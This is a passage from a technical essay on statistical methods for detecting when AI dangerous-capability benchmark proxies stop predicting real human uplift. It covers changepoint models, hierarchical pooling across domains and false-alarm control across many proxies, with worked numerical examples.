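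The evaluator must choose the events at which to raise the hazard before seeing the residuals, as with the date for a t-test. Developers change their methods so often that someone who notices a high fifth residual can almost always find an event just before it. Raising the hazard at that event uses the residual twice, first to choose the date and then as evidence of a change there.

Research on AI progress shows how hard it is to match a break to a cause afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration to April 2024 on its own capabilities index and to October 2024 on METR's measure of how long a task models can complete, a difference as long as the gap between two reruns. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, fits a break in early 2024 and then considers possible causes. The leading candidate is reasoning models,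 but the first of them, o1-preview, came out that September, after the fitted break. Repeating the analysis on random subsets of the data put the 5th and 95th percentiles of the break date at the start of 2023 and May 2024. A commenter proposed stating prior odds for and against a break, such as 4 to 1 against, and then updating them, which would at least make the assumption explicit.

Searching for the best date also produces false breaks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tested a search of this kind on simulated data with no acceleration, and the search reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. For eight residuals with a known variance, an ordinary 5% test applied at every possible date would give a false alarm about one time in five.

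*TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI models choose research experiments, corrects for having searched the data for a break. It finds the best-fitting break in the real series, then repeats the search on 3,000 simulated series without a break to see how strong a break can appear by chance. In a Bayesian analysis, the corresponding safeguard is to publish a dated list of events and their hazards (the prior probability of a change at each event) before each anchor study. The list should include every event of the same kind, even those followed by unremarkable residuals.

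### Gradual drift

Gradual drift has no single date to mark. A random-walk model suits it better because it lets the average residual move a little between every pair of reruns:

average now = previous average + random step

residual = average now + chance error

After each study, the evaluator moves the estimated average part of the way towards the new residual:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (residual - old estimate)

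K = (V + q) / (V + q + 1)

V is the variance of the old estimate, and q is the variance of a step. The chance error has a variance of 1, so K is also the variance of the new estimate. If the baseline is known, V starts at zero.

With steps of 0.35 standard deviations, the estimated average of the invented series is -0.03 after the fourth study and rises to 0.28, 0.40, 0.75 and 0.79 over the next four. The last estimate has a standard error of 0.54, and the probability that the true average exceeds 0.5 is 71%. With steps of 0.1, the final estimate is 0.22 and that probability is 13%. The step size affects the result as much as the hazard does in the abrupt model, and it is just as hard to estimate from eight studies.

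The evaluator also cannot tell from the residuals which model is right. Compared with no drift, the residuals are 1.46 times as probable under the random walk with steps of 0.35, and 1.48 times as probable under one abrupt change of unknown size (standard deviation 1, with dates weighted by the 10% hazard). The choice therefore has to rest on knowledge of the cause. An abrupt model fits a new training method or the release of a powerful tool, while a random walk fits slow learning by users. The random walk is also better when evaluators mainly want to correct the proxy's next prediction, since it always supplies a current estimate of the error. It is poorly suited to deciding whether drift has begun, because it assumes that the average residual is always moving.

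The abrupt model can produce a string of false changes when the average wanders. *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise* (Romano, Rigaill and colleagues, 2020) shows this on the borehole data that Adams and MacKay had used. A standard method that assumed constant averages between changes and independent errors found far too many changes. The paper's own model combines a random walk, occasional jumps and correlated errors, and gives a much more plausible result from about 4,000 measurements. With eight residuals, that model would have nearly as many unknowns as data points. Even in theory, it can't separate the movement at a single date into a jump and an ordinary step of the random walk.

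### A probability or an alarm

Decision-makers usually have to choose between acting now and waiting, and a probability of drift helps them choose. Suppose that ignoring real drift would do four times as much harm as investigating a proxy that still works. Investigating is then worthwhile once the probability of drift exceeds 20%. In the one-change example, the evaluator with the 10% hazard would investigate after the fifth rerun and the one with the 2% hazard after the seventh. By then they agree about what to do, although they still assign different probabilities. If the two errors were equally harmful, the threshold would be 50%, and the evaluator with the 2% hazard would still be waiting after the eighth rerun. The choice of prior therefore matters less when an unnecessary investigation does little harm compared with missing real drift.

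The probability can also trigger an alarm. Xie and colleagues report Shiryaev's proof that raising an alarm when the probability crosses a suitable threshold gives the shortest average delay for a given chance of a false alarm. A threshold of 95% keeps that chance to at most 5%. But both results average over the assumed dates of change, so they hold only if the hazard and the two distributions are right.

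The strongest argument for an ordinary alarm rule is that it doesn't require a hazard. An evaluator can promise in advance that false alarms will be rare, and outsiders can check the promise. This matters when the developer runs the monitoring, because a developer that wants to keep using a convenient proxy could choose a 2% hazard and defend it as reasonable. But readers can easily mistake an alarm, or its absence, for a statement about the probability of drift. With the same residuals and the same 10% schedule, the e-process whose initial stake was divided among possible drift dates stayed far below its threshold, while the probability of drift reached 84%. These results are compatible because the Bayesian calculation started with a 57% probability of drift, whereas the e-process crosses its threshold only when there is strong evidence against no drift.

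When the hazard is small, the odds of drift are roughly the hazard multiplied by the Shiryaev–Roberts sum. That sum was 33.6 after the eighth rerun, so a 2% hazard gives odds of about 0.67, close to the exact 0.73. A reader who prefers another small hazard can multiply it by the same sum.

Evaluators could fix an alarm rule in advance and publish the probability of drift alongside it, for several hazards and shift sizes. They should also publish the factor by which the residuals changed the odds of drift. In the example, this factor is about 4 for a shift of exactly one standard deviation and about 1.5 for a shift of unknown size, whatever the hazard. Neither is strong evidence, but readers who saw only the 84% probability of drift would not know that.

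## Pooling evidence across tasks, domains and developers

A single proxy yields only one or two anchor results a year, but many developers run proxies in several domains, such as biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Partial pooling estimates the residuals from all of them together and pulls the noisy ones towards a common mean. Three short series can be as informative as one much longer series if the domains behave alike, but pooling can hide drift in one domain if they behave differently.

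### Three levels of variation

The usual tool is a hierarchical model, which splits each result into parts belonging to different levels. For proxy residuals on the log-odds scale, the model could be:

task residual = overall mean + domain effect + study effect + task effect + chance error

Tasks are grouped by study, and studies by domain. Developers could replace domains as the top level. The effects at each level have a mean of zero and their own standard deviation. Because each study tests a new model generation, the study effect is the between-generation scatter from the earlier examples.

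The estimate for one domain is then a weighted average:

pooled estimate = w × own estimate + (1 - w) × overall mean

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation between domains and s is the standard error of the domain's own estimate. Suppose τ is 0.3. With a standard error of 0.69, as for the core workflow in the laboratory trial, w is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.476), so the domain's own estimate gets about 16% of the weight. With cell culture's standard error of 0.34, it gets about 44%. If the overall mean is zero, a residual of +0.6 would shrink to +0.10 in the first case and +0.26 in the second.

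A τ of 0.3 means that 95% of domains have odds ratios within a factor of 1.8 of the average. *Meta-analysis of few small studies in orphan diseases* (2016) calls 0.25 moderate and 0.5 substantial for medical trials. Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020), in *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*, also judge τ by the most that other groups could contribute to the estimate for one group. For log odds ratios, that limit is roughly (4/τ)² participants when about half succeed. With τ at 0.3, unlimited data from other domains would be worth at most about 178 extra participants in this one, slightly more than one laboratory trial. With τ at 0.5, the limit falls to 64.

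Leaving out the middle level is an easy mistake that makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.2 between studies and 0.3 between tasks, and each task has its own participants and a chance error of 0.4. For a domain with one five-task study, the pooled estimate should give 50% of the weight to the domain's own data. An evaluator who counted the five tasks as five separate studies would give it 61%. A second five-task study would raise the correct weight to 67%, nearly as much as adding unlimited tasks to the first study would (69%).

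### Five tasks from one trial

The laboratory trial provides real data for the lowest level. The table shows the shrinkage formula applied to the trial's five tasks, with an assumed τ of 0.3 between tasks. The p-values come from the one-sided tests that Hong and colleagues ran on each task separately.

| Task | Odds ratio | Standard error (log scale) | p-value | Own weight | Pooled odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
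| Pipetting | 1.30 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 36% | 1.36 |
| Cell culture | 1.79 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 44% | 1.55 |
| Molecular cloning | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 33% | 1.17 |
| Virus production | 1.65 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 30% | 1.46 |
| RNA quantification | 1.65 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 20% | 1.44 |

This simple version treats the tasks as independent, although the same people attempted all five. Hong and colleagues used a fuller statistical model that predicted each person's success at each task and accounted for that person's skill. They estimated that access to AI models multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.74 to 2.62. The probability of some benefit was 85.5%.

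None of the separate tests was significant, but the pooled analysis showed a modest overall tendency towards uplift. It also moved the estimated success rate on the core workflow from below the control group's (0.79 times) to above it (1.32 times). The interval for that estimate narrowed from 0.24–2.62 to 0.69–2.35, which halved its width on a logarithmic scale. Halving the width would normally take about four times as many participants.

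Most of that improvement came at the lower end. Pooling made it much less likely that the models had seriously hindered people, but the upper limit fell only from 2.62 to 2.35. The pooled analysis is therefore only slightly more reassuring about dangerous uplift than the original result.

The analysis was also post hoc. Hong and colleagues ran it after low completion rates had weakened their planned tests, and they compared four models before choosing one. The four models gave similar pooled estimates but different estimates for individual tasks. The credible interval does not account for the choice of model. The code is public, so a future trial could preregister the same model.

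Giving the five tasks a common mean may be a mistake. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often produced wrong sequences and reagents for molecular cloning. The low cloning result may therefore be real, in which case pooling makes the estimate worse by raising the odds ratio from 0.82 to 1.17. Participants also had to succeed at cell culture before they could produce virus, so some of the apparent uplift in virus production may be cell culture's uplift counted again. If everyone who produced virus had passed cell culture, the virus production success rates among those who passed were 26% with models and 21% without, an odds ratio of 1.3 instead of 1.65.

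### Too few groups to measure their spread

The five tasks provide almost no information about τ. Their log odds ratios differ by less than chance error alone would typically produce, so the standard estimate of τ is zero. Taken literally, that would mean assigning every task the same uplift.

Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, explains that data from a hierarchical model can never rule out a spread of zero between groups. With few groups, they can't rule out a very large spread either. The prior for this spread, τ, therefore strongly influences the estimates. In an invented example, four domains have residuals of 0.0, +0.1, -0.1 and +0.8, each with a standard error of 0.34. The table gives the estimate for the fourth domain.

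| Treatment of τ | Average own weight | Estimate for the fourth domain |
|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 100% | +0.80 |
| Uniform prior | 55% | +0.53 |
| Half-normal prior, scale 1 | 47% | +0.48 |
| Half-normal prior, scale 0.5 | 38% | +0.43 |
| Single best estimate (0.23) | 31% | +0.38 |
| Complete pooling | 0% | +0.20 |

A half-normal prior is the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero, so it favours small values without excluding larger ones. A uniform prior treats all positive values alike. Gelman recommends the uniform prior when there are at least about five groups. It doesn't produce a valid result with one or two groups, and it can produce an absurd one with three.

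Gelman shows this with the effects of coaching on a school test scored from 200 to 800, where the spread in effects between schools could realistically be at most about 100 points. The uniform prior worked well with eight schools but left a long tail of impossibly high values with only three. A half-Cauchy prior removed most of that tail. It declines more slowly than a half-normal, so the estimate can still be large if the data strongly support a large spread.

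Most later advice is to use a half-normal prior. A post on Gelman's blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), favours a scale of 1. Röver and colleagues, whose examples have two to five studies, suggest 0.5 for log odds ratios. That prior has a median of 0.34 and puts 5% of its probability above 1. They find it roughly consistent with the spread in a large database of medical meta-analyses, though uplift studies could easily vary more. *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity* (2016) recommends the wider scale of 1 when very large differences are possible.

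Gelman, as well as Röver and colleagues, warn against the inverse-gamma prior, once a common default. Its supposedly uninformative versions concentrate probability near zero, so an arbitrary setting can determine how much the group estimates shrink. *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021), however, found in simulations that inverse-gamma priors mostly gave shorter intervals with similar coverage, but more biased estimates of the spread.

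Frequentist corrections need no prior, so outsiders can check the calculation without agreeing on one, as they can with an ordinary alarm rule. The best known, the Hartung-Knapp correction, calculates the standard error from the observed spread of the group results and replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with one from Student's t distribution, which is 3.18 for four groups. In the example, the interval around the mean residual of 0.20 widens from ±0.40 to ±0.65.

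But the correction applies to the average across domains, and an evaluator also needs to know whether the fourth domain has drifted. Shrinking that domain's estimate would still require a value of τ. A prior on τ is better suited to this because it averages over the plausible values. For drift monitoring, the half-normal with scale 1 seems the safer default, since it allows larger values of τ, which shrink each domain's estimate less. Evaluators should also publish the result with scale 0.5 because, as Röver and colleagues caution, the answer may largely reproduce the prior when there are so few groups.

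### Drift confined to one domain

Suppose the fourth proxy in the invented example has drifted and the other three still work. Analysed alone, the fourth domain has a 95% interval from 0.13 to 1.47, which excludes zero. Pooling with τ at 0.3 lowers its estimate to 0.46 and gives an interval from -0.04 to 0.97. The drift is no longer detected, because three unrelated proxies still work. Pooling also raises the estimates for those three to between +0.07 and +0.16, so they appear to have drifted slightly.

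Adding more stable domains makes the problem worse because it lowers both the common mean and the estimated spread. Shrinkage is reasonable if large residuals in single domains are usually noise, and it reduces false alarms when someone monitors many proxies. It is a poor choice when the likely causes of drift are specific to one domain. For example, a new laboratory-planning tool could make a virology proxy obsolete without affecting a cybersecurity one.

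An average across tasks can hide an exception. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, access to models raised novices' overall accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. But on one of the eight task sets, a long virology exercise, novices with models scored 0.534 and those without scored 0.582. The researchers had given participants the key scientific paper, which probably removed much of the searching that a model could have helped with. If a rerun dropped that exercise, the pooled uplift could rise without any change in the models.

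Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by pooling only the estimate of scatter and estimating drift separately in each domain, so that no domain's residual is pulled towards another's. If four domains each had four studies and their own calibration line, a shared estimate of the residual variance would have eight degrees of freedom instead of two, and the 95% multiplier would fall from 4.30 to 2.31. In the earlier calibration example, generation E's predicted odds ratio would then range from about 0.9 to 8.6 instead of 0.3 to 23.

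This still assumes that results scatter by similar amounts in every domain. Gelman describes partially pooling the standard deviations themselves in experiments with several sources of variation. In an example with nine sources, one of which had a single degree of freedom, this mainly removed implausibly high values and left most central estimates alone.

### Correlations that exist in no group

Pooling can also make a useless proxy look good. Schultzberg constructs two classes of product change. Within each class, test effects and user effects are uncorrelated, and each has a variance of 1. Both effects average -3 in the first class and +3 in the second.

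Combining the classes adds the variation between their averages, so each variance becomes 1 + 9 = 10 and the covariance becomes 0 + 9 = 9. The squared correlation is therefore 9²/(10 × 10) = 0.81. A line fitted to the combined data has a slope of 0.9, even though test scores have no predictive value within either class.

The same could happen with capability proxies. If biology models had low scores and low uplift while cybersecurity models had high scores and high uplift, the proxy would look excellent in the combined data, even if scores did not predict uplift among biology models. A developer that used the fitted line to compare two biology models would then be misled. Giving each domain its own unpooled intercept prevents this error, because the slope then depends only on differences within domains.

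Schultzberg also simulates a less extreme case, with squared correlations of 0.72 in one class and 0.02 in the other. Pooling the classes gives 0.27, which represents neither class well. He then applies the pooled rule to the class with the lower correlation, aiming for at most 5% of changes released without a user experiment to fail to help users. The actual rate is 10.6%. A rule fitted to that class alone would require an experiment for every change.

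Model generations can form classes too. In the earlier calibration example, suppose generations A and B predate reasoning models and C and D are reasoning models. The line through all four has a slope of 0.5, but the slope within each pair is 1.5. The line through C and D predicts a log odds ratio of 1.5 for generation E, so the residual falls from +0.6 to +0.1. The apparent drift could come from fitting one line to two kinds of model. Four anchor studies are too few to test this, because a line through two points always fits them perfectly.

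Schultzberg proposes two checks:

- Fit a separate slope for each class and test whether the slopes are equal.
- Predict the results of cases left out of the fit, then regress the actual results on the predictions. If the relationship holds, the intercept should be 0 and the slope 1.

Both checks need far more data than uplift studies provide. With four studies per domain and the invented variances used earlier, the difference between two domains' slopes has a standard error of 0.5. The first check would have 80% power only for a difference of at least 1.4, nearly three times the slope. Schultzberg's headline data had 10 classes with 9 to 27 cases each, and he could not establish or rule out a relationship in any of them.

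Held-out prediction is no more decisive about whether to pool across tasks. Hong and colleagues chose between their models using cross-validation, which repeatedly predicts observations left out of the fit. The model that pooled across tasks scored -309.0 and the one that did not scored -310.8 (higher is better), a difference too small to clearly favor pooling. The data could show that people differ in skill, since allowing for those differences improved the score by more than 50 points.

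When the checks are this weak, researchers have to choose the groups using their knowledge of the subject. Schultzberg insists on fixing the groups before estimating anything.

### What belongs in one pool

An evaluator can pool groups if, before seeing the results, they have no reason to expect a larger residual in one group than in another. Statisticians call such groups exchangeable. The groups can differ, as long as nobody can predict the direction of the difference. If somebody can predict it, the evaluator should include the reason in the model as a variable or analyze the groups separately.

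By this standard, repeated studies with the same tasks and type of participant are the best candidates for pooling. Different planning tasks within biology are plausible candidates. The four domains in the study by Gupta and colleagues shared a design, which favours pooling them, but only the radiological one met the study's criteria for material uplift. Pooling biology with cybersecurity is questionable. A model can test its own code on a computer, while a novice in a laboratory also needs manual skill, so there is good reason to expect the proxies in these two domains to fail at different times.

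On present evidence, laboratory and computer-based studies should not be pooled. The computer-based study's odds ratio was 4.16, or 1.43 on the log scale, while the unweighted average for the five laboratory tasks, which used models of about the same age, was 0.33 on that scale. For a difference of 1.1 to be typical of two randomly chosen groups, τ would have to be about 1.15. Röver and colleagues cite a classification that calls anything above 1 "fairly extreme". With τ that high, even the pooled estimate for cell culture would give 92% of the weight to cell culture's own data, so pooling would achieve little.

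These figures concern uplift, but a drift monitor would pool residuals. Different levels of uplift don't prevent pooling if each kind of study has its own calibration line. But nobody has enough matched results to fit those lines, so we don't know whether the residuals would be similar.

### Sharing results between developers

Pooling across developers would add anchor results faster than any one company could alone. But the laboratory trial can't supply separate results for each developer, because participants chose freely among three companies' models. OpenAI's models accounted for 41.7% of the text generated, Google's for 32.6% and Anthropic's for 25.7%. Comparing heavy users of different companies' models would lose the benefit of random assignment, since people who prefer different models may also differ in skill.

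Developers would need to run the same anchor tasks with the same time limits, success criteria and control conditions. They would also need the same version of each proxy, because a software update can reorder models with similar scores. Including the same reference model in every study would help separate differences between developers' models from differences between their trials.

The data could be modest. For each task, a developer would report the number of people in each group, the number who succeeded, the exact model version, its proxy score and whether safeguards were active. Verdicts such as "below the threshold" would not be enough. For scored tasks, the developer would report means and standard deviations. It would also have to disclose when two models shared a control group. None of this requires publishing a hazardous protocol.

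Selective sharing is a harder problem. If companies contributed only studies with reassuring results, the average residual would be too low and a drifting proxy would look sound. Leaving out models with unremarkable proxy scores would cause a different bias. Schultzberg shows that his correction for noise fails when the records include only changes that passed an earlier screen. Companies could avoid both problems by registering every study before it starts and reporting every result.

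Some of the necessary cooperation already exists. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers, helped fund the laboratory trial, and staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon advised on its design. A shared register of anchor results would require more cooperation, because each company would have to disclose results that might show its own model giving more uplift than its proxy had indicated.

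## Monitoring many proxies without too many false alarms

An evaluator who monitors twenty proxies will get false alarms far more often than one who monitors a single proxy, even if every chart works as designed. Suppose each proxy has its own independent CUSUM chart, which adds up evidence of drift across reruns. With a limit of h = 2, each chart gives a false alarm about every 39 reruns, so the twenty charts together give one about every two reruns, or once a year.

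For the whole set to average one false alarm in 39 reruns again, each chart has to average about 780 reruns between false alarms. By Siegmund's approximation, this requires a limit of about 4.8. The evaluator then needs about 10 reruns instead of 4.4 to detect a one-standard-deviation shift in a single proxy. At two reruns a year, detection takes about five years instead of 2.2.

| Independent proxies | Limit for each chart | Delay for a shift of 1 SD in one proxy |
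|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 4.4 reruns |
| 5 | 3.5 | 7.3 reruns |
| 20 | 4.8 | 10.0 reruns |
| 100 | 6.4 | 13.2 reruns |

Each fivefold increase in the number of proxies adds about three reruns to the detection delay. Here that means relying on a faulty test for another year and a half, whereas in a factory that takes readings every minute, the same delay would last about three minutes.

### Which error to control

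The strictest option is to limit the chance of even one false alarm, called the family-wise error rate. *Correcting for multiple-testing in multi-arm trials* gives the example of four independent tests at the 5% level, which together have a 19% chance of at least one false positive when no real effects exist. For twenty tests, the chance is 64%.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms raised. If an evaluator flags ten proxies and one still works, that is a family-wise error, but the false discovery proportion is only 10%. Evaluators can also control the average time to the first false alarm, as in the calculation above.

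Controlling the average time to a false alarm does not control the other two. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) prove this in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*. If no proxy ever drifts, every alarm is false, so an evaluator who waits for the first alarm and reports it has a false discovery rate of 100%, even if that alarm takes 10,000 observations on average to arrive.

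### Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg

The simplest way to control the family-wise error rate is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With twenty proxies and a 5% level, the evaluator flags a proxy only if its p-value is at most 0.0025.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.0025, the second with 0.0050, the third with 0.0075 and so on. They find the largest p-value that is within its limit, then flag that proxy and every proxy with a smaller p-value. The table shows the five smallest of twenty invented p-values. The other fifteen are above 0.08.

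| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Benjamini–Yekutieli limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0007 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 | 0.0014 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 | 0.0021 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 | 0.0028 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 | 0.0035 |

Bonferroni flags one proxy and Benjamini–Hochberg flags four. The last column shows a stricter version of Benjamini–Hochberg that is valid however the p-values depend on one another. It divides each Benjamini–Hochberg limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20, about 3.6, and flags nothing.

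Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, avoid that penalty by using e-values. An e-value is a measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if there is no drift, such as the gambler's money when an evaluator stops an e-process. Their procedure, e-BH, finds the largest k for which k proxies have e-values of at least K/(αk), and flags those proxies. Here K is the total number of proxies and α is the target false discovery rate. The procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below α however the e-values depend on each other. With twenty proxies and a 5% target, a proxy flagged alone needs an e-value of at least 400, while four flagged together need only 100 each.

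This approach has less power to detect drift. A residual of 2.81 has a one-sided p-value of 0.0025, just low enough for Bonferroni, but it multiplies a bet on a one-standard-deviation shift by only 10. If one proxy drifted by one standard deviation, a dollar bet on that shift just as the drift began would typically take 12 reruns to become $400.

### Reporting at the first alarm

Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg suit a review of all the proxies on a date fixed in advance. In practice, people tend to report when something looks wrong, which can invalidate these methods' error guarantees. Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 data streams over 400 observations to test an existing method that applies Benjamini–Hochberg to CUSUM charts. The method was designed to keep the false discovery rate at 5% on any fixed date. When no stream had changed and monitoring stopped at the first alarm, the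 rate was 91%.

Their remedy is to let the permitted error grow in proportion to the expected length of monitoring. They call the ratio of the two "error over patience". An evaluator who will monitor for at most eight reruns and wants a false discovery rate of at most 5% sets α to 0.05/8. The evaluator then applies the e-BH rule to the Shiryaev–Roberts sums, which add a new bet at every rerun. The 5% limit holds for any stopping rule within the eight reruns, including stopping at the first alarm. In the simulations, the false discovery rate at the first alarm fell from 91% to 2.7%.

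For twenty proxies, the limit is 3,200 divided by the number flagged, so it is never below 160. The sum in the invented eight-study series reached 33.6, so none would be flagged even if all twenty proxies had reached that value. Starting from one dollar, the evidence would typically need 16 reruns to reach 3,200 after a shift of one standard deviation, but only four after a shift of two standard deviations if the bets were designed for a shift of that size. Over eight reruns, a guarantee this strong is therefore useful only against large drifts.

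A rule called SHEREF, from *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (2025), uses lower limits early on. It divides each Shiryaev–Roberts sum by the elapsed time, then applies e-BH. It also allows sensors to join or leave the network, as proxies do when developers introduce and retire tests. But its guarantee holds only on fixed dates, so it fits a scheduled annual report better than continuous monitoring.

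Both rules concern the set of streams flagged at the time of the report. If a developer permanently retires each proxy as soon as a rule flags it, the errors accumulate and Dandapanthula and Ramdas's guarantee no longer applies.

### Proxies that share an anchor

The calculations for twenty independent charts assume that each proxy has its own anchor studies, which would be too expensive to run. Evaluators would more likely check several virology and laboratory-planning tests against the same uplift trial. If the volunteers in that trial happened to be unusually skilled with models, the residuals for all of those tests would rise at once.

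With the invented variances used earlier, sampling noise, which is common to all the proxies, contributes 0.06 to each residual's variance, and between-generation scatter contributes 0.04. If the scatter is entirely separate for each proxy, any two residuals have a correlation of 0.06/0.10 = 0.6. If half the scatter is also common, because some models explain things better than any test reveals, the correlation is 0.8.

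At a correlation of 0.6, the average of twenty residuals is only as precise as the average of 1.6 independent ones. If a shift affects every proxy, monitoring that average would reduce the detection delay from 4.4 reruns to about 3.2. If the twenty residuals were independent, one rerun would usually be enough.

The correlation makes false alarms rarer but causes them to occur together. Suppose an evaluator tests all twenty proxies once at the one-sided 5% level and none has drifted.

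| | Independent | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of false alarms | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 64% | 29% |
| Average number when there is at least one | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Chance of ten or more | 1 in 90 million | 1 in 50 |

Ten proxies would fail at once by chance in one anchor study in fifty. An evaluator who saw this and assumed the proxies were independent would be almost certain that something had changed.

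*Statistical consideration when adding new arms to ongoing clinical trials* describes the same clustering of false positives in medical trials where several drugs share one control group.

Wang and Ramdas note that Benjamini–Hochberg still controls the false discovery rate when the test statistics are normal and positively correlated, which covers one-sided tests of residuals from a shared anchor. But that rate is an average over many possible studies. With shared noise, most studies produce no false alarms and a few produce many, so a 5% rate is weak evidence that a particular batch of alarms is reliable.

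The calibration lines add another shared error, since evaluators fit all of them to the same past anchor results. If those results were too low by chance, every proxy will show positive residuals at every rerun. Neither Benjamini–Hochberg nor e-BH protects against this, because both require valid p-values or e-values.

### Separating common shifts from proxy-specific ones

*Monitoring Multiple Stream Processes* (Liu, MacKay and Steiner, 2008) studies a truck factory where four machines measured the wheel alignment of trucks from one production line. If one machine's average moved away from the others, that machine was probably at fault. If all four moved equally, the measurements could not show whether the trucks or the machines had changed. The paper therefore recommends one chart for the overall average and another for the differences between machines.

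Evaluators can divide proxy residuals in the same way. Suppose four proxies have residuals of +0.6, +0.5, +0.7 and +0.6 on the log-odds scale. All four are within 0.1 of their average, +0.6, so they share a cause, which could be a new tool that makes models more useful, a change in the trial, or chance. A repeated-model arm would help separate these explanations.

If the residuals are instead 0.0, +0.1, -0.1 and +0.8, the fourth proxy predicted too little uplift compared with the other three, perhaps because its scores have saturated or the model refuses some of its questions. An unusually low residual would suggest that a proxy's questions had leaked.

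Comparing proxies also removes the anchor's noise, because subtracting one residual from another cancels the anchor result, leaving only the difference between the two predictions. In the twenty-proxy example, the difference between one proxy and the average of the others has a standard deviation of 0.21, compared with 0.32 for a single residual. With a limit strict enough for twenty charts, detecting a shift of 0.32 in one proxy would take about five reruns instead of ten.

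Because the anchor result cancels out, evaluators can make this comparison for every new model without waiting for an uplift study. Anthropic published Virology Capabilities Test scores for nine models in about a year, so five comparisons might take months instead of years. But successive models from one developer are closely related, and their deviations may be too similar to count as separate evidence. The comparison also can't show which proxy is right, because if nineteen tests have leaked and one hasn't, the one that hasn't will look faulty.

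The proxies' differences from their common average are negatively correlated with one another (-0.05 for twenty equally variable proxies), so the guarantee for positively correlated statistics does not cover them. A correlation that small probably matters little, but evaluators who want a guarantee can use e-BH.

### Changes in a few proxies or in most of them

An evaluator who only wants to know whether any proxy has drifted can combine the evidence from all of them into one statistic. This usually raises an alarm sooner than testing each proxy separately, because moderate evidence from several proxies can add up. It does not identify which proxies have drifted.

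The best statistic depends on how many proxies are affected. Adding up the CUSUM values works well when most of them drift, but if only one does, the noise from the others hides it. A mixture statistic, which Xie and colleagues describe in their survey, reduces that noise:

sum over all proxies of log(1 - p + p × multiplier)

Here p is the share of proxies that the evaluator expects to be affected, and the multiplier is exp(residual - 0.5), as in the e-process. Suppose one of twenty proxies has a residual of 3 and the rest have 0. Summing the log multipliers gives 2.5 - 19 × 0.5 = -7, which looks like strong evidence against any change. With p = 0.05, the mixture statistic is +0.07, because each unaffected proxy now subtracts only 0.02. If all twenty residuals were 1, the plain sum would be +10 and the mixture statistic only +0.6.

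*Optimal Sequential Detection by Sparsity Likelihood* (Huang, 2023) compares several such statistics on 100 independent streams. The table gives the average number of observations needed to detect a one-standard-deviation shift when false alarms occur about once every 5,000 observations.

| Streams that changed | Sum of CUSUMs | Mixture, p = 0.1 | Sparsity likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.2 | 31.6 | 25.9 |
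| 3 | 23.0 | 14.2 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 6.7 | 6.0 |
| 30 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The sparsity likelihood, Huang's own method, converts each stream's evidence to a p-value and gives extra weight to very small ones. It is the fastest of the three in every row. All the delays would be shorter with a limit suited to uplift studies, where 5,000 reruns would take 2,500 years.

These statistics are risky for proxies that share an anchor. If an evaluator averaged twenty residuals with a correlation of 0.6 but treated them as independent, a test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate would actually have a 32% rate. The evaluator should first separate the common shift, then apply the mixture statistic to the remaining differences. Proxies in different domains with separate trials come closer to the independence the method assumes.

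Some evaluators may want an alarm only when several proxies have drifted. Xie and colleagues describe a rule that can check for drift in at least five of twenty proxies by adding up the 16 smallest CUSUM values. If only four proxies have drifted, the sum usually excludes their large values. A similar rule protects sensor networks against a few compromised sensors. This approach would be a poor choice for an evaluator with one especially important proxy, because that proxy could fail completely without raising an alarm.

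### Choosing the proxy that still agrees

With twenty proxies, a developer can usually find one that matches the latest anchor study. In the invented example, the proxy-specific part of each residual has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the lowest of twenty such values averages -0.37. If real uplift rose by 0.37 on the log scale relative to every proxy, multiplying the odds ratio by 1.45, the best-matching proxy would typically show no drift. A developer could choose that proxy honestly, believing that the best-matching test is the most valid one.

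If the developer keeps that proxy, the next anchor study will probably expose the problem, because the favourable chance error is unlikely to recur. But if the developer chooses again after each study, the reported residual can stay near zero for years. A critic could make the opposite mistake by always citing the worst proxy, because the highest standardized residual among twenty independent proxies averages +1.9 even when all of them still work.

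Wang and Ramdas offer a correction for the critic's kind of selection. If someone picks five of twenty proxies by any method, even after seeing the e-values, they can apply e-BH to those five at a level of 5% × 5/20 = 1.25%. This gives the same thresholds as analyzing all twenty at 5%, so narrowing the list brings no advantage.

No threshold can correct for alarming proxies that a developer leaves out. The developer would have to publish the list of proxies before each anchor study and report every residual afterwards. It should also keep calculating a retired proxy's residuals for a few reruns, because a proxy dropped just after a large positive residual may have been the one giving the right warning.

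### The dispute over strict correction

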